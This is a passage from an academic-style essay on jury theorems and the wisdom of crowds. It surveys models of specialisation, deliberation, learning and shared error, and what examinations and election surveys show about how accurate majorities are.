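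Specialists can also divide up a single decision. In *Is Specialization Desirable in Committee Decision Making?*, Ben-Yashar, Koh and Nitzan (2012) consider three equally able people judging a project with three components, such as its technology, its market and its management. Anyone who looks at only one component judges the whole project correctly with probability 0.9, 0.8 or 0.7, depending on the component. If each member takes a different component, the majority is right with probability 0.902. If each picks a component at random, everyone has a competence of 0.8 and the majority is right with probability 0.896. This is the familiar gain from varying competence around a fixed average.

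If every member looks at all three components and follows the majority of the three impressions, each is right with probability 0.902, and a majority vote raises the committee's accuracy to 0.973. But this calculation assumes that three people who examine the same component form independent impressions of it, so the committee has nine pieces of evidence instead of the specialists' three. If they all formed the same impressions, they would always vote alike and reach 0.902, as the specialists do. Ben-Yashar and colleagues also take everyone's expertise as given, so they leave out a common reason to specialise, which is that people get better at what they concentrate on.

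### Learning before the vote

Arrhenius and Markström look for the benefit of different backgrounds in the time before the vote. Their example is a committee planning a railway bridge over a gorge. Its members include a geologist, an expert on explosives, a railway engineer and someone in charge of the budget. Each learns something lasting from the others. The engineer can also rule out some designs because the geologist is in the room, but learns only a little geology and so will mostly lose this ability when the committee disbands. Arrhenius and Markström count both the lasting knowledge and the temporary ability as increases in the engineer's competence.

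The model itself is simple. Everyone starts as a coin-tosser, and after t hours of study has a competence of

p(t) = 1/2 + ct,

up to a maximum of 1, where c is the learning rate. The committee has a fixed total of T hours, perhaps because the budget for salaries is fixed. One person can use all of it, or n people can each use T/n. If everyone learns at the same rate, the single person does better. An amount of time that raises one person's competence from 0.5 to 0.8 raises each of three people's only to 0.6, and their majority reaches 0.648.

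When competence is near one half, a small rise in every member's competence raises majority accuracy by a fixed multiple of that rise, which is 3/2 for three voters, 15/8 for five and 35/16 for seven. Each of the n members has only 1/n of the time, so the group overtakes the single person at the outset only if the ratio of its learning rate to the single person's is greater than n divided by this multiple.

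| Group size | Critical learning rate, relative to a single person |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 8/3 ≈ 2.67 |
| 7 | 16/5 = 3.2 |
| 11 | 256/63 ≈ 4.06 |
| Large n | about √(nπ/2) |

Here π is the circle constant. For 101 voters, the critical rate is about 12.6.

What one member learns matters only if the other members split evenly, because only then is that member's vote decisive. When votes are close to coin tosses, two other voters split evenly half the time, four three-eighths of the time and six five-sixteenths of the time. The critical rates are the reciprocals of these probabilities. In a large group, most of what members learn has no effect on the result, because a single vote is rarely decisive.

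Learning faster than the critical rate guarantees a group only an early lead. If three people learn 2.25 times as fast as one, they stay ahead until both the group and the single person reach an accuracy of about 0.885, and then the single person overtakes them. To stay ahead until the single person becomes infallible, they must learn at least three times as fast, because each of them is then at least as competent as the single person throughout. Arrhenius and Markström expect a group with varied backgrounds to learn quickly at first and then slow down. In their example, competence in a group of three rises with t to the power 0.55, and the single person overtakes the group at an accuracy of about 0.94.

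Arrhenius and Markström conclude that merely having a crowd produces no "wisdom of the crowd" and that communication is necessary. This conclusion depends on two features of their model. One is that a single person who studies long enough becomes infallible. They also consider a variant in which nobody's competence can rise above 2/3. A single person then stays at 2/3, while three people voting by majority reach 20/27, or about 0.74, without communicating or learning faster. The three match the single person once the total time is about twice what that person needs to reach 2/3.

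The other feature, the fixed total of hours, suits a paid committee but not an electorate, where an additional voter takes no study time away from anyone else. If everyone has the same amount of time, Condorcet's theorem applies, and the larger group wins when learning rates are equal. Arrhenius and Markström calculate that a single expert would have to learn more than 2.18 times as fast as seven ordinary voters to beat them early on.

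Arrhenius and Markström present their model as the first, to their knowledge, to include the benefits of a heterogeneous group satisfactorily. But the model has no measure of how much the members' backgrounds differ. The learning rate is an input, so three identical people who learned quickly would produce the same curves as the bridge committee. Arrhenius and Markström acknowledge this and leave open how different ways of working together lead to different rates of learning. We can therefore use the model to calculate how much faster a diverse group would have to learn to justify its size, but it gives no reason to think that the group would learn that fast. The example of the lawyers and engineers also shows that different background competences can help even when nobody learns.

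Arrhenius and Markström simulate one kind of difference between members, their level of competence. One voter improves steadily, while the others drift toward the average competence of those close enough to their own level. In one case with four voters, everyone eventually improves. But when the leading voter learns twice as fast, the group ends up worse off, because that voter gets too far ahead to influence the others, whose competence settles just above one half.

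### Deriving the gain from shared evidence

*Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2024) fills in much of what the learning model leaves open. In its model, people form opinions from sources, which can be facts, arguments or personal perspectives. Each source yields a number, positive if it supports one option and negative if it supports the other. The numbers are independent and normally distributed, with mean 1 or −1 depending on which option is right and standard deviation σ. People add up the numbers from their sources and vote according to the sign of the total, which is the rational way to use this evidence. Someone with k sources is right with probability Φ(√k/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Diversity is the extent to which people have different sources.

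With σ = 2, a person with one source has a competence of 0.691. Three people with the same source always vote alike, so neither voting nor talking improves on this. Three people with different sources reach 0.773 by majority vote without discussion. If they first share everything they know, each has all three sources and a competence of 0.807, and they always vote alike. In this model, different knowledge improves the decision even though nobody has a bias to remove.

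Suppose the bridge committee has one report each on geology, engineering and finance. Reading a report takes an hour for someone in that field and three hours for anyone else, and discussion takes no time. With three hours in total, a lone geologist can finish only the geology report and is right with probability 0.691. Three geologists with an hour each do no better, because they all read the same report. A geologist, an engineer and an accountant with an hour each can read all three reports and reach 0.807. The lone geologist would need seven hours to match them. Different backgrounds make learning faster here because each person already knows enough to read one of the reports quickly.

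The example also shows a problem with Arrhenius and Markström's calculations, which treat the votes as independent. Three independent voters with a competence of 0.807 would have a majority accuracy of about 0.90. The bridge committee reaches only 0.807, because the discussion that made its members more competent also gave them identical evidence. It is hard to get both faster learning and independent votes if people learn by sharing what they know.

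Partial discussion can be worse than none. Suppose the three members describe their reports one at a time and vote before everyone has finished.

| Reports shared | Average competence | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.691 | 0.773 |
| One | 0.737 | 0.752 |
| Two | 0.776 | 0.760 |
| All three | 0.807 | 0.807 |

Average competence rises at every step, but the majority does worse after one or two reports than with no discussion. After one report, all three members rely on it, so a misleading report affects every vote. After two, the two members who presented them have the same evidence and always outvote the third, who has all the evidence.

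Dietrich and Spiekermann call this "overcounting widespread evidence", and they identify four situations in which discussion does harm by making it worse. People may start with entirely separate evidence, as here. They may be very bad at sharing what they know but very good at absorbing what others share. Some pieces of evidence may be much easier to share than others, or much easier to absorb. Dietrich and Spiekermann recommend that discussion involve everyone and favour no piece of evidence, although it may favour some people over others.

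Discussion more reliably corrects two other failures of voting. Voting gives equal weight to people with strong and weak evidence, and it doesn't combine facts that are informative only together. For example, suppose a bridge is safe only with shallow foundations on hard rock or deep foundations on soft rock, and all four combinations are equally likely. A geologist who knows only the rock and an engineer who knows only the foundations can each only guess, and a majority of any number of them is right half the time. If they tell each other what they know, they are always right. Of the examples here, this one best fits Arrhenius and Markström's idea. The gain cannot come from cancelling biases or from spreading competence unevenly, because before the discussion everyone is unbiased and has a competence of one half.

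Dietrich and Spiekermann also separate what discussion can achieve from what a larger group can. A group may fall short because nobody has some of the relevant evidence, or because each member has only part of it. Adding people helps with missing evidence if they bring new sources. Discussion of the kind described here can spread what the members already know, but it cannot uncover evidence that nobody has. Even a group that collects and shares evidence perfectly is limited by the evidence that exists. With five sources and σ = 2, that limit is 0.868.

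In one of their simulations with these figures, each person starts with a 20 percent chance of knowing any given source, and has a 50 percent chance of sharing each source they know and an 85 percent chance of absorbing what others share. As the group grows, its accuracy approaches the limit if the members talk, but stays below it if they only vote. Dietrich and Spiekermann can guarantee that a large group reaches the limit without discussion only if everyone has more than about an 87 percent chance of knowing each source.

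### Simulated juries with one-sided and merely different evidence

*How Diversity Helps Jury Decisions*, by Grim, Singer and colleagues, simulates both kinds of diversity in one model. Each case has 100 reasons of varying strength for or against guilt, and the correct verdict is the one that all of them together support. Twelve jurors start with 15 reasons each and take turns sharing one at random until they all agree. The jurors belong to two groups. Half of the reasons are available to everyone, and each group has exclusive access to a different quarter.

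In one version, the reasons known only to one group all point to guilt, and those known only to the other all point to innocence. Jurors from a single group then have one-sided evidence, which works like a shared bias, and juries with six members from each group do best. In another version, the reasons known only to each group are a random mixture, so the groups know different things but neither leans toward a verdict. Mixed juries still do slightly better, but accuracy drops only when one group is nearly or completely absent.

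The number of reasons each jury starts with helps explain why the second benefit is so small. Members of a jury drawn from one group start with about 70 of the 100 reasons between them, and members of an evenly mixed jury with about 83. The uniform jury has less evidence, but that evidence is a fair sample of the whole unless the exclusive reasons are one-sided, which skews it. The size of the gap between the two versions depends on these settings, and a smaller pool of common reasons would make different knowledge more valuable.

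Grim and colleagues also find that the accuracy of evenly split juries rises from about 78.6 to 83.5 percent when jurors hear only a tenth of what the other group says. Both groups in this simulation have access to the same reasons, so different knowledge doesn't explain the improvement. The jurors take longer to agree, so each ends up with more reasons, about 45 on average instead of 36. Requiring a uniform jury to deliberate for longer might well have the same effect.

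### When learning makes voters more alike

Sharing evidence makes voters more competent and more alike, and the balance between these effects may change over time. Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2026), in *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments*, model this with two equations for a jury of n identical members. Competence p and the correlation c between any two votes change at the rates

dp/dt = αp(p_max − p) − βpc

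dc/dt = γp(1/(n − 1) − c) − δc.

The jurors start out independent and better than chance. The first term of the first equation describes ordinary learning, which slows as competence approaches its maximum, p_max. The second term represents groupthink, on the assumption that people who agree with one another stop thinking for themselves. In the second equation, more competent jurors come to agree faster, while new information or second thoughts gradually reduce their agreement. The constants α, β, γ and δ set the speed of each process. A person working alone has no one to agree with, so their competence eventually reaches p_max.

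If all four constants are 1 and p_max is 0.8, the jurors settle at the following values.

| Jury size | Each juror's competence | Correlation | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| 7 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.86 |

A single person would reach 0.8, so juries of three and five do worse and a jury of seven does better. Kaniovski and Zaigraev prove that, with these constants, juries of three or five do worse than a single person for every p_max below 1. Juries of seven or more can do better, unless p_max is close to one half or to 1.

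The advantage of larger juries comes partly from the model's limit on the correlation between votes, which is stricter for larger juries. Kaniovski and Zaigraev ignore correlations among three or more votes, as does one of the theorems in Kaniovski's earlier paper. This simplification requires the correlation between pairs of votes to be small, so they cap it at 1/(n − 1), which is 0.5 for three jurors but only about 0.17 for seven. In a real jury of seven, groupthink could push the correlation above that cap. Kaniovski and Zaigraev note that the model does not suit large electorates, where votes may be more strongly correlated.

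They also describe a related model, published by Mulligan in 2024, in which the correlation comes from an opinion leader who makes voters more competent as well as more alike. In that model, some influence can be beneficial, but letting the leader's influence grow without limit is never best.

Arrhenius and Markström's learning model assumes that group members learn faster than a person working alone, while Kaniovski and Zaigraev's assumes that they learn more slowly. Neither paper derives its assumption from what the members know. In the second model, a jury does much better if agreement wears away quickly. If δ is 10 instead of 1, each of three jurors settles at a competence of 0.76 and their majority reaches 0.85, which is better than a single person. Kaniovski and Zaigraev mention surprising information as one cause of such changes, and people with different backgrounds might supply it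 more often. But the jurors in the model are identical, so the model cannot test this.

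## Biases that the whole electorate shares

Biases cancel only if some voters err in the opposite direction. If everyone has seen the same misleading evidence or holds the same mistaken belief, no choice of members will balance the committee, and adding voters makes the majority more likely to choose the wrong answer. How often this happens limits how accurate even a very large electorate can be. Voters who rely on different sources can raise that limit, but a second source is often not enough.

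### Common causes

A secret ballot prevents one vote from influencing another, but it does not make votes statistically independent. Anything that influences several votes at once is a common cause, and it can make people who have never met right or wrong together. According to a principle associated with the philosopher Reichenbach, if things that don't affect each other coincide more often than chance would predict, they have a common cause, and the correlation disappears once we hold that cause fixed.

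In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) imagine a government asking a panel of economists, who cannot communicate with one another, in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. If the public evidence makes the banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will get the answer wrong. The same happens if they all interpret the evidence using the same faulty theory. Even weather that gives everyone a headache would correlate their votes, although it has no bearing on the economy. In each case, learning that one economist was wrong is evidence that the shared circumstances were bad, and so that the others were wrong too.

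The correlation between X-voters comes only from their leaning toward option a, so it disappears when we hold the state fixed. These economists remain correlated, because the evidence may or may not point to a recession even when one is coming.

### Independence or competence

Suppose all voters rely on the same source to answer many questions. The source is sound on 80 percent of the questions, and each voter is right on these with probability 0.7. It is misleading on the other 20 percent, where each voter is right with probability 0.3. Misleading questions are equally common whether a or b is right, so the voters have no standing bias toward either option. Once we know whether the source is sound on a question, the votes on it are independent.

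Each voter's overall competence is 0.62 in both states, but the votes have a correlation of about 0.11, so Condorcet's theorem does not apply. If we hold the quality of the source fixed, the votes become independent. The theorem still does not apply, because competence on misleading questions is then only 0.3, and the theorem requires more than 0.5.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dietrich and Spiekermann present this as a general dilemma. To make independence plausible, we have to hold fixed nearly everything that influences several votes. The more we hold fixed, the less plausible it becomes that voters are better than chance in every circumstance. Jurors may be right in most criminal cases and still be wrong in most of those where a lying witness seems honest. Independence and competence are rarely both plausible for the same set of fixed facts, although they don't contradict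 each other.

Requiring competence to be above one half only on average, rather than in every circumstance, would not solve the problem. Dietrich and Spiekermann give an example in which half the questions are easy, with a competence of 0.99, and half are difficult, with a competence of 0.49. Average competence is 0.74, but the majority in a very large electorate is right only on the easy questions, which is half the time. Majority accuracy declines slowly as the electorate grows, from a peak of 0.742 with three voters to 0.71 with 101.

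### The competence-sensitive theorem

Dietrich and Spiekermann's solution is to require that competence be high more often than it is low. For any amount, competence must exceed one half by that amount at least as often as it falls short by the same amount. For example, it must be 0.7 at least as often as it is 0.3. If this holds, all voters have the same competence in any given circumstance, and their votes are independent once the common causes are fixed, then majority accuracy never falls as the (odd) group grows. It tends to

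P(the facts favour the truth) + ½ · P(the facts are neutral).

"Facts" here means everything held fixed. They favour the truth if competence is above one half and are neutral if it is exactly one half. If the evidence is sound on 70 percent of questions, uninformative on 10 percent and misleading on 20 percent, the probability that the majority is right approaches 0.75 as the electorate grows.

Accuracy does not fall as the group grows, because circumstances in which competence is ½ + ε are at least as likely as those in which it is ½ − ε. Let u and v be their respective probabilities, so that u ≥ v. If the majority is right with probability P in the better circumstances, it is right with probability 1 − P in the worse ones. Together they contribute uP + v(1 − P), or v + (u − v)P, to overall accuracy. P rises with the size of the group by Condorcet's theorem, so this contribution also rises,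 or stays constant if u equals v.

In the example with one source, accuracy rises toward 0.8 and cannot pass it.

| Voters | Accuracy on sound questions | Accuracy on misleading questions | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| 25 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| 101 | almost 1 | almost 0 | 0.80 |

With 101 independent voters of competence 0.62, accuracy would be 0.99.

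No quota can correct this, because about 70 percent vote for a both when a is right and the source is sound and when b is right and the source is misleading. In the electorate of X-voters, by contrast, a higher quota solved the problem. Raising competence on sound questions from 0.7 to 0.9 wouldn't help a large electorate either. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that their theorem restores the importance of education and discussion, which seem unnecessary if large crowds are infallible. In this example, education and discussion would help only by making people better than chance on questions that now mislead them.

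### Adding another source

The theorem assumes that a question that misleads one voter misleads everyone equally. Suppose instead that some voters use a second source, which is also misleading on 20 percent of questions, independently of the first. When one source is sound and the other misleading, users of the sound source vote correctly with probability 0.7 and the others with probability 0.3. In a large electorate, the majority is then right if the sound source has more users and wrong if it has fewer. Accuracy therefore stays at 0.8, the share of questions on which the more popular source is sound, however many people use the other one. An even split also gives 0.8, because the majority is then right half the time when the sources disagree.

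With three such sources and equal numbers of users, the majority is right whenever at least two sources are sound, which has a probability of 0.896. With five, the probability is 0.942. In effect, there are only as many independent votes as there are sources. If more than half the electorate relies on one source, the others make no difference to the result. If everyone has a separate source, the votes are independent and accuracy tends to 1 as the electorate grows.

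These gains belong to large groups. Three people with three separate sources reach 0.677, compared with 0.670 if they share one.

A second source is much more useful if misleading evidence has a weaker effect than sound evidence. Suppose people with a misleading source are right with probability 0.45 instead of 0.3. When one source is sound and the other misleading, voters with the sound one are right with probability 0.7, which is 0.2 above one half, while the others are only 0.05 below it. The majority is then right as long as more than 20 percent of voters use the sound source. If each source has more than 20 percent of the voters, a large electorate is wrong only when both sources mislead, so its accuracy is 0.96. For this to work, the two groups of voters need to go wrong on separate occasions, but they don't need opposite leanings.

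### Why moderate-sized groups can do best

If everyone uses one source and each voter is right with probability 0.45 when that source misleads, the electorate no longer meets Dietrich and Spiekermann's condition, because competence is sometimes 0.45 but never 0.55. The electorate's accuracy then peaks at about 0.85 with 33 voters and falls toward 0.8 as more voters join.

Galesic (2017), in *Social learning strategies*, presents a model of such cases, developed with Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos. A committee faces easy tasks, on which each member is right with probability p_E, and difficult ones, on which each is right with probability p_D, below one half. If a share e of the tasks is easy, the average accuracy of a committee of n is

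e · P(n, p_E) + (1 − e) · P(n, p_D),

where P(n, p) is the binomial formula for majority accuracy. An environment is "friendly" if p_E is further above one half than p_D is below it. In a friendly environment, a group quickly gains nearly all it can on easy tasks, while its accuracy on difficult tasks keeps falling.

The Santa Fe Institute, where Galesic works, attributes the advantage of small groups to chance. A small group is a noisy sample of all the experts, so most of its members can be right even when most experts are wrong. Kao (2014) similarly concludes that noise in small animal groups protects individuals from the harm done by correlated information.

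Galesic estimates the two competences from published data in four fields. The group sizes and accuracies below come from the formula, assuming that 80 percent of tasks are easy. Accuracy therefore approaches 0.8 in every field as the group grows.

| Field | Competence on easy tasks | Competence on difficult tasks | One person | Best size | Accuracy at best size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 5 | 0.83 |
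| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 11 | 0.85 |
| Economics | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 9 | 0.86 |
| General knowledge | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 7 | 0.84 |

If only 60 percent of tasks are easy, the best sizes are 3, 7, 5 and 5. These figures fit Galesic's advice that teams of five to nine can match or beat larger ones when surprising mistakes are possible.

According to *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds*, an abstract by Galesic and colleagues, moderate sizes are best whenever the environment is friendly and easy tasks are more common than difficult ones. These conditions guarantee that accuracy eventually falls as a group grows, but not that it rises first. With competences of 0.99 and 0.1 and 60 percent easy tasks, one person is right with probability 0.634 and three with probability 0.611. Going from one member to three helps only if

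e(2p_E − 1)p_E(1 − p_E) > (1 − e)(1 − 2p_D)p_D(1 − p_D).

All four fields meet this condition with 60 or 80 percent easy tasks.

The result is not a reason to hold elections with seven voters. Galesic notes that choices between policies and candidates often have no right answer, and that everyone's preferences should count. Even when there is a right answer, shrinking the group does little to correct shared error. In economics, a group of nine is right on difficult tasks only a third of the time, and it has no advantage over a large group if a difficult task is certain to mislead every member.

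### Committed leaders and social contact

Voters can also share an error by copying one another. Braha and de Aguiar model an electorate of "free" voters, who have no information of their own, and a few leaders, who never change their minds. At each step, one free voter meets a randomly chosen person, either a leader or another free voter, and adopts that person's opinion with probability r and the opposite opinion otherwise. After a long campaign, the free voters decide by majority.

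Suppose three leaders favour the right option, two favour the wrong one, and free voters always copy (r = 1). Each free voter then ends up right with probability 3/5. Every free voter's opinion can be traced back to a leader through the people it was copied from. If two voters' trails meet before they reach a leader, the two vote alike. This happens with probability 1/(1 + number of leaders), here 1/6, which is also the correlation between their votes.

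As this electorate grows, its accuracy tends to about 0.69, compared with 0.6 for a single voter. If the free voters had no contact with each other, their votes would be independent and accuracy would tend to 1. With thirty leaders against twenty, competence is still 0.6, but the correlation falls to about 0.02 and the limit rises to about 0.92. The distribution of votes is the same as in the urn model described earlier, with leaders in place of the original balls.

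Braha and de Aguiar prove that if r is above one half and more leaders favour the right option than the wrong one, the majority beats a single free voter but does worse than it would without contact. If r is also below 1, both the individual voter and the majority approach the accuracy of a coin toss as the electorate grows. With three leaders against two and r = 0.9, a free voter's competence is 0.57 among five free voters and 0.516 among 101. Without contact, it would be 0.58 in both cases.

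This collapse depends on the number of leaders staying fixed. With only five leaders in an electorate of a million, a voter almost never meets one, and repeated contrary reactions gradually remove the leaders' influence. If the number of leaders grew in proportion to the electorate, competence would stay above one half, the correlation would vanish and accuracy would tend to 1.

Braha and de Aguiar also simulate networks of 501 free voters with about eight contacts each. Networks where a few people have very many contacts produce stronger correlations and less accurate majorities than random networks. Rings, where people know only their neighbours, do better than random networks because influence stays more local and votes are less correlated. In all of these networks, majorities are still less accurate than they would be without contact. But people in the model exchange opinions without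 reasons or evidence, so they can learn nothing from one another that the leaders could not have told them directly.

### The miracle of aggregation

These models show the effect of shared errors but not how common they are among real voters. Many economists and political scientists have argued that voters' errors matter little because ignorant votes cancel out. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, the economist Caplan illustrates this "miracle of aggregation" with an electorate in which 99 percent of voters know nothing and choose at random between two candidates. Each candidate gets about 49.5 percent of the total vote from these voters, so the informed 1 percent decide the election.

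The argument works only if the electorate is large and uninformed voters are almost equally likely to choose either option. If 1 percent of voters are informed and all of them vote correctly, the majority is right with probability 0.62 among 1,001 voters, 0.84 among 10,001 and almost 1 among a million. But if the uninformed choose the wrong option 51 percent of the time, average competence falls to 0.495 and the majority of a million voters will almost certainly be wrong. If 10 percent are informed, the majority of a large electorate is still likely to be right as long as the uninformed choose wrongly less than about 55.6 percent of the time.

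Caplan argues that the public makes systematic errors about economics. People underestimate the benefits of markets and of dealing with foreigners, confuse prosperity with employment, and are too pessimistic about the economy. The main evidence is the 1996 Survey of Americans and Economists on the Economy, in which 1,510 members of the public and 250 economists with doctorates were asked the same 37 questions. Forty-seven percent of the public thought "too many immigrants" was a major reason the economy was not doing better, while Caplan reports that 80 percent of the economists thought it was not a reason at all.

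Caplan explains these biases by arguing that voters choose beliefs partly for comfort. A false belief about trade does an individual voter almost no harm, since one vote hardly ever changes the outcome, whereas a false belief about drinking can ruin the person who holds it. If the same beliefs appeal to most people, that appeal is a common cause of their votes that has nothing to do with the evidence.

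### Simulating informed votes

In *Uninformed Votes* (1996), the political scientist Larry Bartels tested the miracle of aggregation without using experts. He used data from the National Election Studies, academic surveys in which interviewers rated how well informed each respondent seemed, for the six US presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. He estimated how votes varied with characteristics such as age, income, race and religion, letting the effect of each characteristic depend on how informed the person was. He then predicted how each respondent would have voted with the same characteristics but the highest level of information. For example, if well-informed nurses support the challenger more than other nurses do, the method raises nurses' predicted support for the challenger.

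On average, a voter's probability of choosing a candidate differed by about ten percentage points from the simulated probability for the same voter if informed. If ignorance only added random noise, these differences would cancel out across the electorate. Much of the effect did cancel out, but incumbents still did almost five points better than they would have with informed voters, and Democratic candidates almost two points better. Errors of that size could decide a close election but not a landslide.

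Scott Althaus applied the same general approach to policy opinions in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003), comparing people who do well on tests of political knowledge with demographically similar people who do badly. Caplan considers the findings compatible with the survey of economists.

The simulations measure the distance from informed opinion, not from the right answer. They also assume that ill-informed people would vote like well-informed people of the same age, income and so on if they learned more. But well-informed people may also differ in other ways, such as having stronger party loyalties, and the method would count the effects of those differences as effects of information.

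### Are experts a fair benchmark?

Some errors are clear without expert judgment. Caplan cites a survey in which 41 percent of Americans named foreign aid as one of the two largest areas of the federal budget, while only 14 percent named Social Security. But most of the evidence for the four economic biases depends on the assumption that economists are right when they disagree with the public.

Critics object that economists are well paid, have secure jobs and may favor markets for ideological reasons. *Systematically Biased Beliefs About Economics* (Caplan 2002) tested this objection by adjusting statistically for such differences between economists and the public. Self-interest accounted for less than 20 percent of the gap in their beliefs. Adjusting for ideology and party made the gap slightly larger, because the typical economist in the survey was a moderate Democrat. Caplan also points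 out that general education moves people's answers in the same direction as training in economics on 19 of the 37 questions, and in the opposite direction on only two.

This is a good answer to the charge of self-interest, but it does not rule out errors that come from economics itself. Economists share textbooks, methods and assumptions, so agreement among 250 of them is much weaker evidence than 250 independent judgments would be. Dietrich and Spiekermann's panel of 2007 is an example of this problem. Adjusting statistically for income or party cannot remove this shared influence, because every economist has had the training. The agreement between education and economic training has the same weakness if universities teach everyone the same assumptions. Caplan considers this possibility but thinks it more likely that educated people know more and think more clearly.

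The Richmond Fed reports that a later comparison by the economists Sapienza and Zingales again found a substantial gap between experts and the public. But the two groups may also be answering different questions. The economist David Henderson, whom the Richmond Fed quotes, says people often confuse economists' views about what a policy would do with their views about whether it is desirable. Someone who calls immigration a major economic problem may partly be expressing a preference rather than making a factual error. This objection applies much less to the foreign aid figures.

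Overcoming Bias' *Are The Big Four Econ Errors Biases?* accepts that the errors are correlated but questions the word "biases" if they come mainly from ignorance of economics. Correlated errors don't cancel out in a vote, whatever their cause, but the cause matters for the remedy because teaching should correct ignorance more easily than it corrects beliefs that people hold for comfort.

The survey is good evidence that the public's disagreements with economists do not cancel out. It is weaker evidence about how often a majority chooses the wrong policy, because estimating that would require knowing which disputed answers are wrong and how much each affects people's votes.

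### How probable is a competent electorate?

Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, asks how likely the theorem's conclusion is before we have any evidence about voters. In the basic model, each voter's competence is drawn independently from the same probability distribution on the range from 0 to 1. If the distribution's mean is above one half, the probability that majority accuracy tends to 1 as the electorate grows is 1. If the mean is exactly one half, as in a uniform distribution, that probability is zero. If the mean is below one half, majority accuracy almost surely tends to 0.

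When mean competence is exactly one half, the conclusion fails because accuracy does not approach 1 as the electorate grows, but it does not approach 0 either. If competences are evenly spread between 0 and 1, half of all large electorates are more accurate than a coin toss, though only about 3.5 percent have an accuracy above 0.9.

With a million voters, lowering the assumed mean competence from 0.51 to 0.49 turns an almost certain correct majority into an almost certain wrong one. No one could justify choosing either figure without evidence. Romaniega Sancho takes one half as the neutral starting point and concludes that applying the theorem requires strong evidence of competence.

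The assumption that competences are independent draws matters even more. It implies that we would learn nothing about the next voter from finding that a million others had an average competence of 0.6, which is hard to believe of people who share schools and newspapers. Romaniega Sancho shows that if all voters instead have the same unknown competence, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, the probability that the theorem holds is one half rather than zero.

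We can also treat voters' mean competence as uncertain, so that evidence about some voters is evidence about the rest. The probability that the majority is right in a very large electorate of independent voters then equals the probability that the mean is above one half (leaving aside a mean of exactly one half). Someone who is 80 percent confident that voters are better than chance on average should be 80 percent confident that the majority will be right. The extreme results of 0 and 1 therefore come from assuming that the mean is known.

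Romaniega Sancho proposes giving more competent voters extra weight, while everyone keeps a weight of at least one. In this model, suitable weights make the majority's accuracy tend to 1 almost surely, even if most voters are worse than chance, provided that some are better. The weights cannot help on a question where the same source has misled everyone, because then no voter is better than chance.

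## What has been measured in groups and committees

Gaps in knowledge and biases can produce the same pattern of right and wrong votes, as the example of the lawyers and the voters who lean toward option a showed. To tell them apart, we need to measure how accurate each member is in each state and how strongly members' errors correlate within each state. Over all questions, the correlation between two lawyers' errors is 0.19, the same as between two leaning voters' errors. On questions where a is right, the correlation drops to zero for the leaning voters but stays at 0.19 for the lawyers, because these questions still cover both law and engineering. Only the leaning voters are more accurate in one state than in the other.

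Measuring the correlation between members accurately takes many questions with known answers. For a single pair of members, a correlation estimated from N questions has a standard error of roughly 1/√N, so distinguishing a correlation of 0.1 from zero takes about 400 questions in each state. Pooling many pairs helps, but few human committees decide hundreds of questions whose right answers later become known.

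### Examinations and election surveys

In *Information, Individual Errors, and Collective Performance*, Miller (1996) analyzed 127 multiple-choice tests that he had given to undergraduate classes over about twenty years. For each test, he invented an extra student who gave the class's most popular answer to every question. The average real student got 61.7 percent of the answers right, and the invented student got 86.6 percent. The invented student beat the class average on every test and had a median rank of third, but the best real student on each test averaged 92.1 percent.

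Shared errors help explain the missing 13 percent. If all questions had been equally hard, with four options and wrong answers spread evenly among them, thirty independent students would, as a group, have picked the right answer about 99.9 percent of the time. Instead, wrong answers clustered on appealing options in "tricky" questions. When Miller reused a question in a later semester, a class of entirely different students clustered on the same wrong answer, so mixing students from different years would not have corrected the mistake.

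Miller gives no correlations between students' errors and does not compare mixed classes with uniform ones. The tests are good evidence that a group's vote is more accurate than its typical member, but not that diversity makes the vote more accurate.

The size of a majority is also not a reliable sign of whether people share an error. If voters were independent, equally competent and better than chance, a larger majority would always be stronger evidence that the majority is right. In *The relationship between crowd majority and accuracy for binary decisions*, Lee and Lee (2017) compared majority size with accuracy in nine domains and found that the relationship took many forms.

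Miller also used the American National Election Studies of 1984 and 1988, in which 1,989 and 1,775 people placed the presidential candidates and their parties on political scales. On average across sixteen items, 51 percent of respondents put the two sides in the right order, 10 percent reversed them, and 39 percent saw no difference or gave no answer. Among those who chose a side, the majority was right on every item.

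This result is less impressive than it sounds, because anyone who knew that the Democrats were to the left of the Republicans could answer nearly every item correctly. In 1984, 15.5 percent of respondents got all eight items right. Fewer than 1 percent would have done so if their answers to different items had been independent.

Miller then simulated votes in which people's interests conflict. He treated each respondent's own position on an issue as their true interest. He then compared a referendum on the issue with an election in which people backed the candidate they thought was closer to their position. The election reversed the referendum's result on four of the sixteen issues. On aid to minorities in 1984, for example, support for the majority position fell from 54.3 percent in the referendum to 47.7 percent in the election. In all four reversals, people on the minority side made fewer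 mistakes about the candidates. If mistakes had been equally common on both sides, they would have moved the result toward a tie without reversing it.

This comes close to measuring accuracy in each state, since it separates people for whom one candidate was the right choice from people for whom the other was. But the two groups contain different people, so comparing them does not show whether any individual voter leans toward one candidate.

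### Why demographic variety is a weak proxy

An organisation that wants its members to make different errors can rarely observe those errors in advance, so it may choose people who differ in sex, age, politics or background. De Oliveira and Nisbett (2018), in *Demographically diverse crowds are typically not much wiser than homogeneous crowds*, tested how well this works for numerical estimates. University of Michigan's *Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group's predictions* (2018) describes nine tasks, including predicting football scores, candidates' votes and ratings of books. The researchers averaged the answers of eight participants to form each crowd. Demographically mixed crowds were sometimes more accurate than uniform ones, but typically only very slightly.

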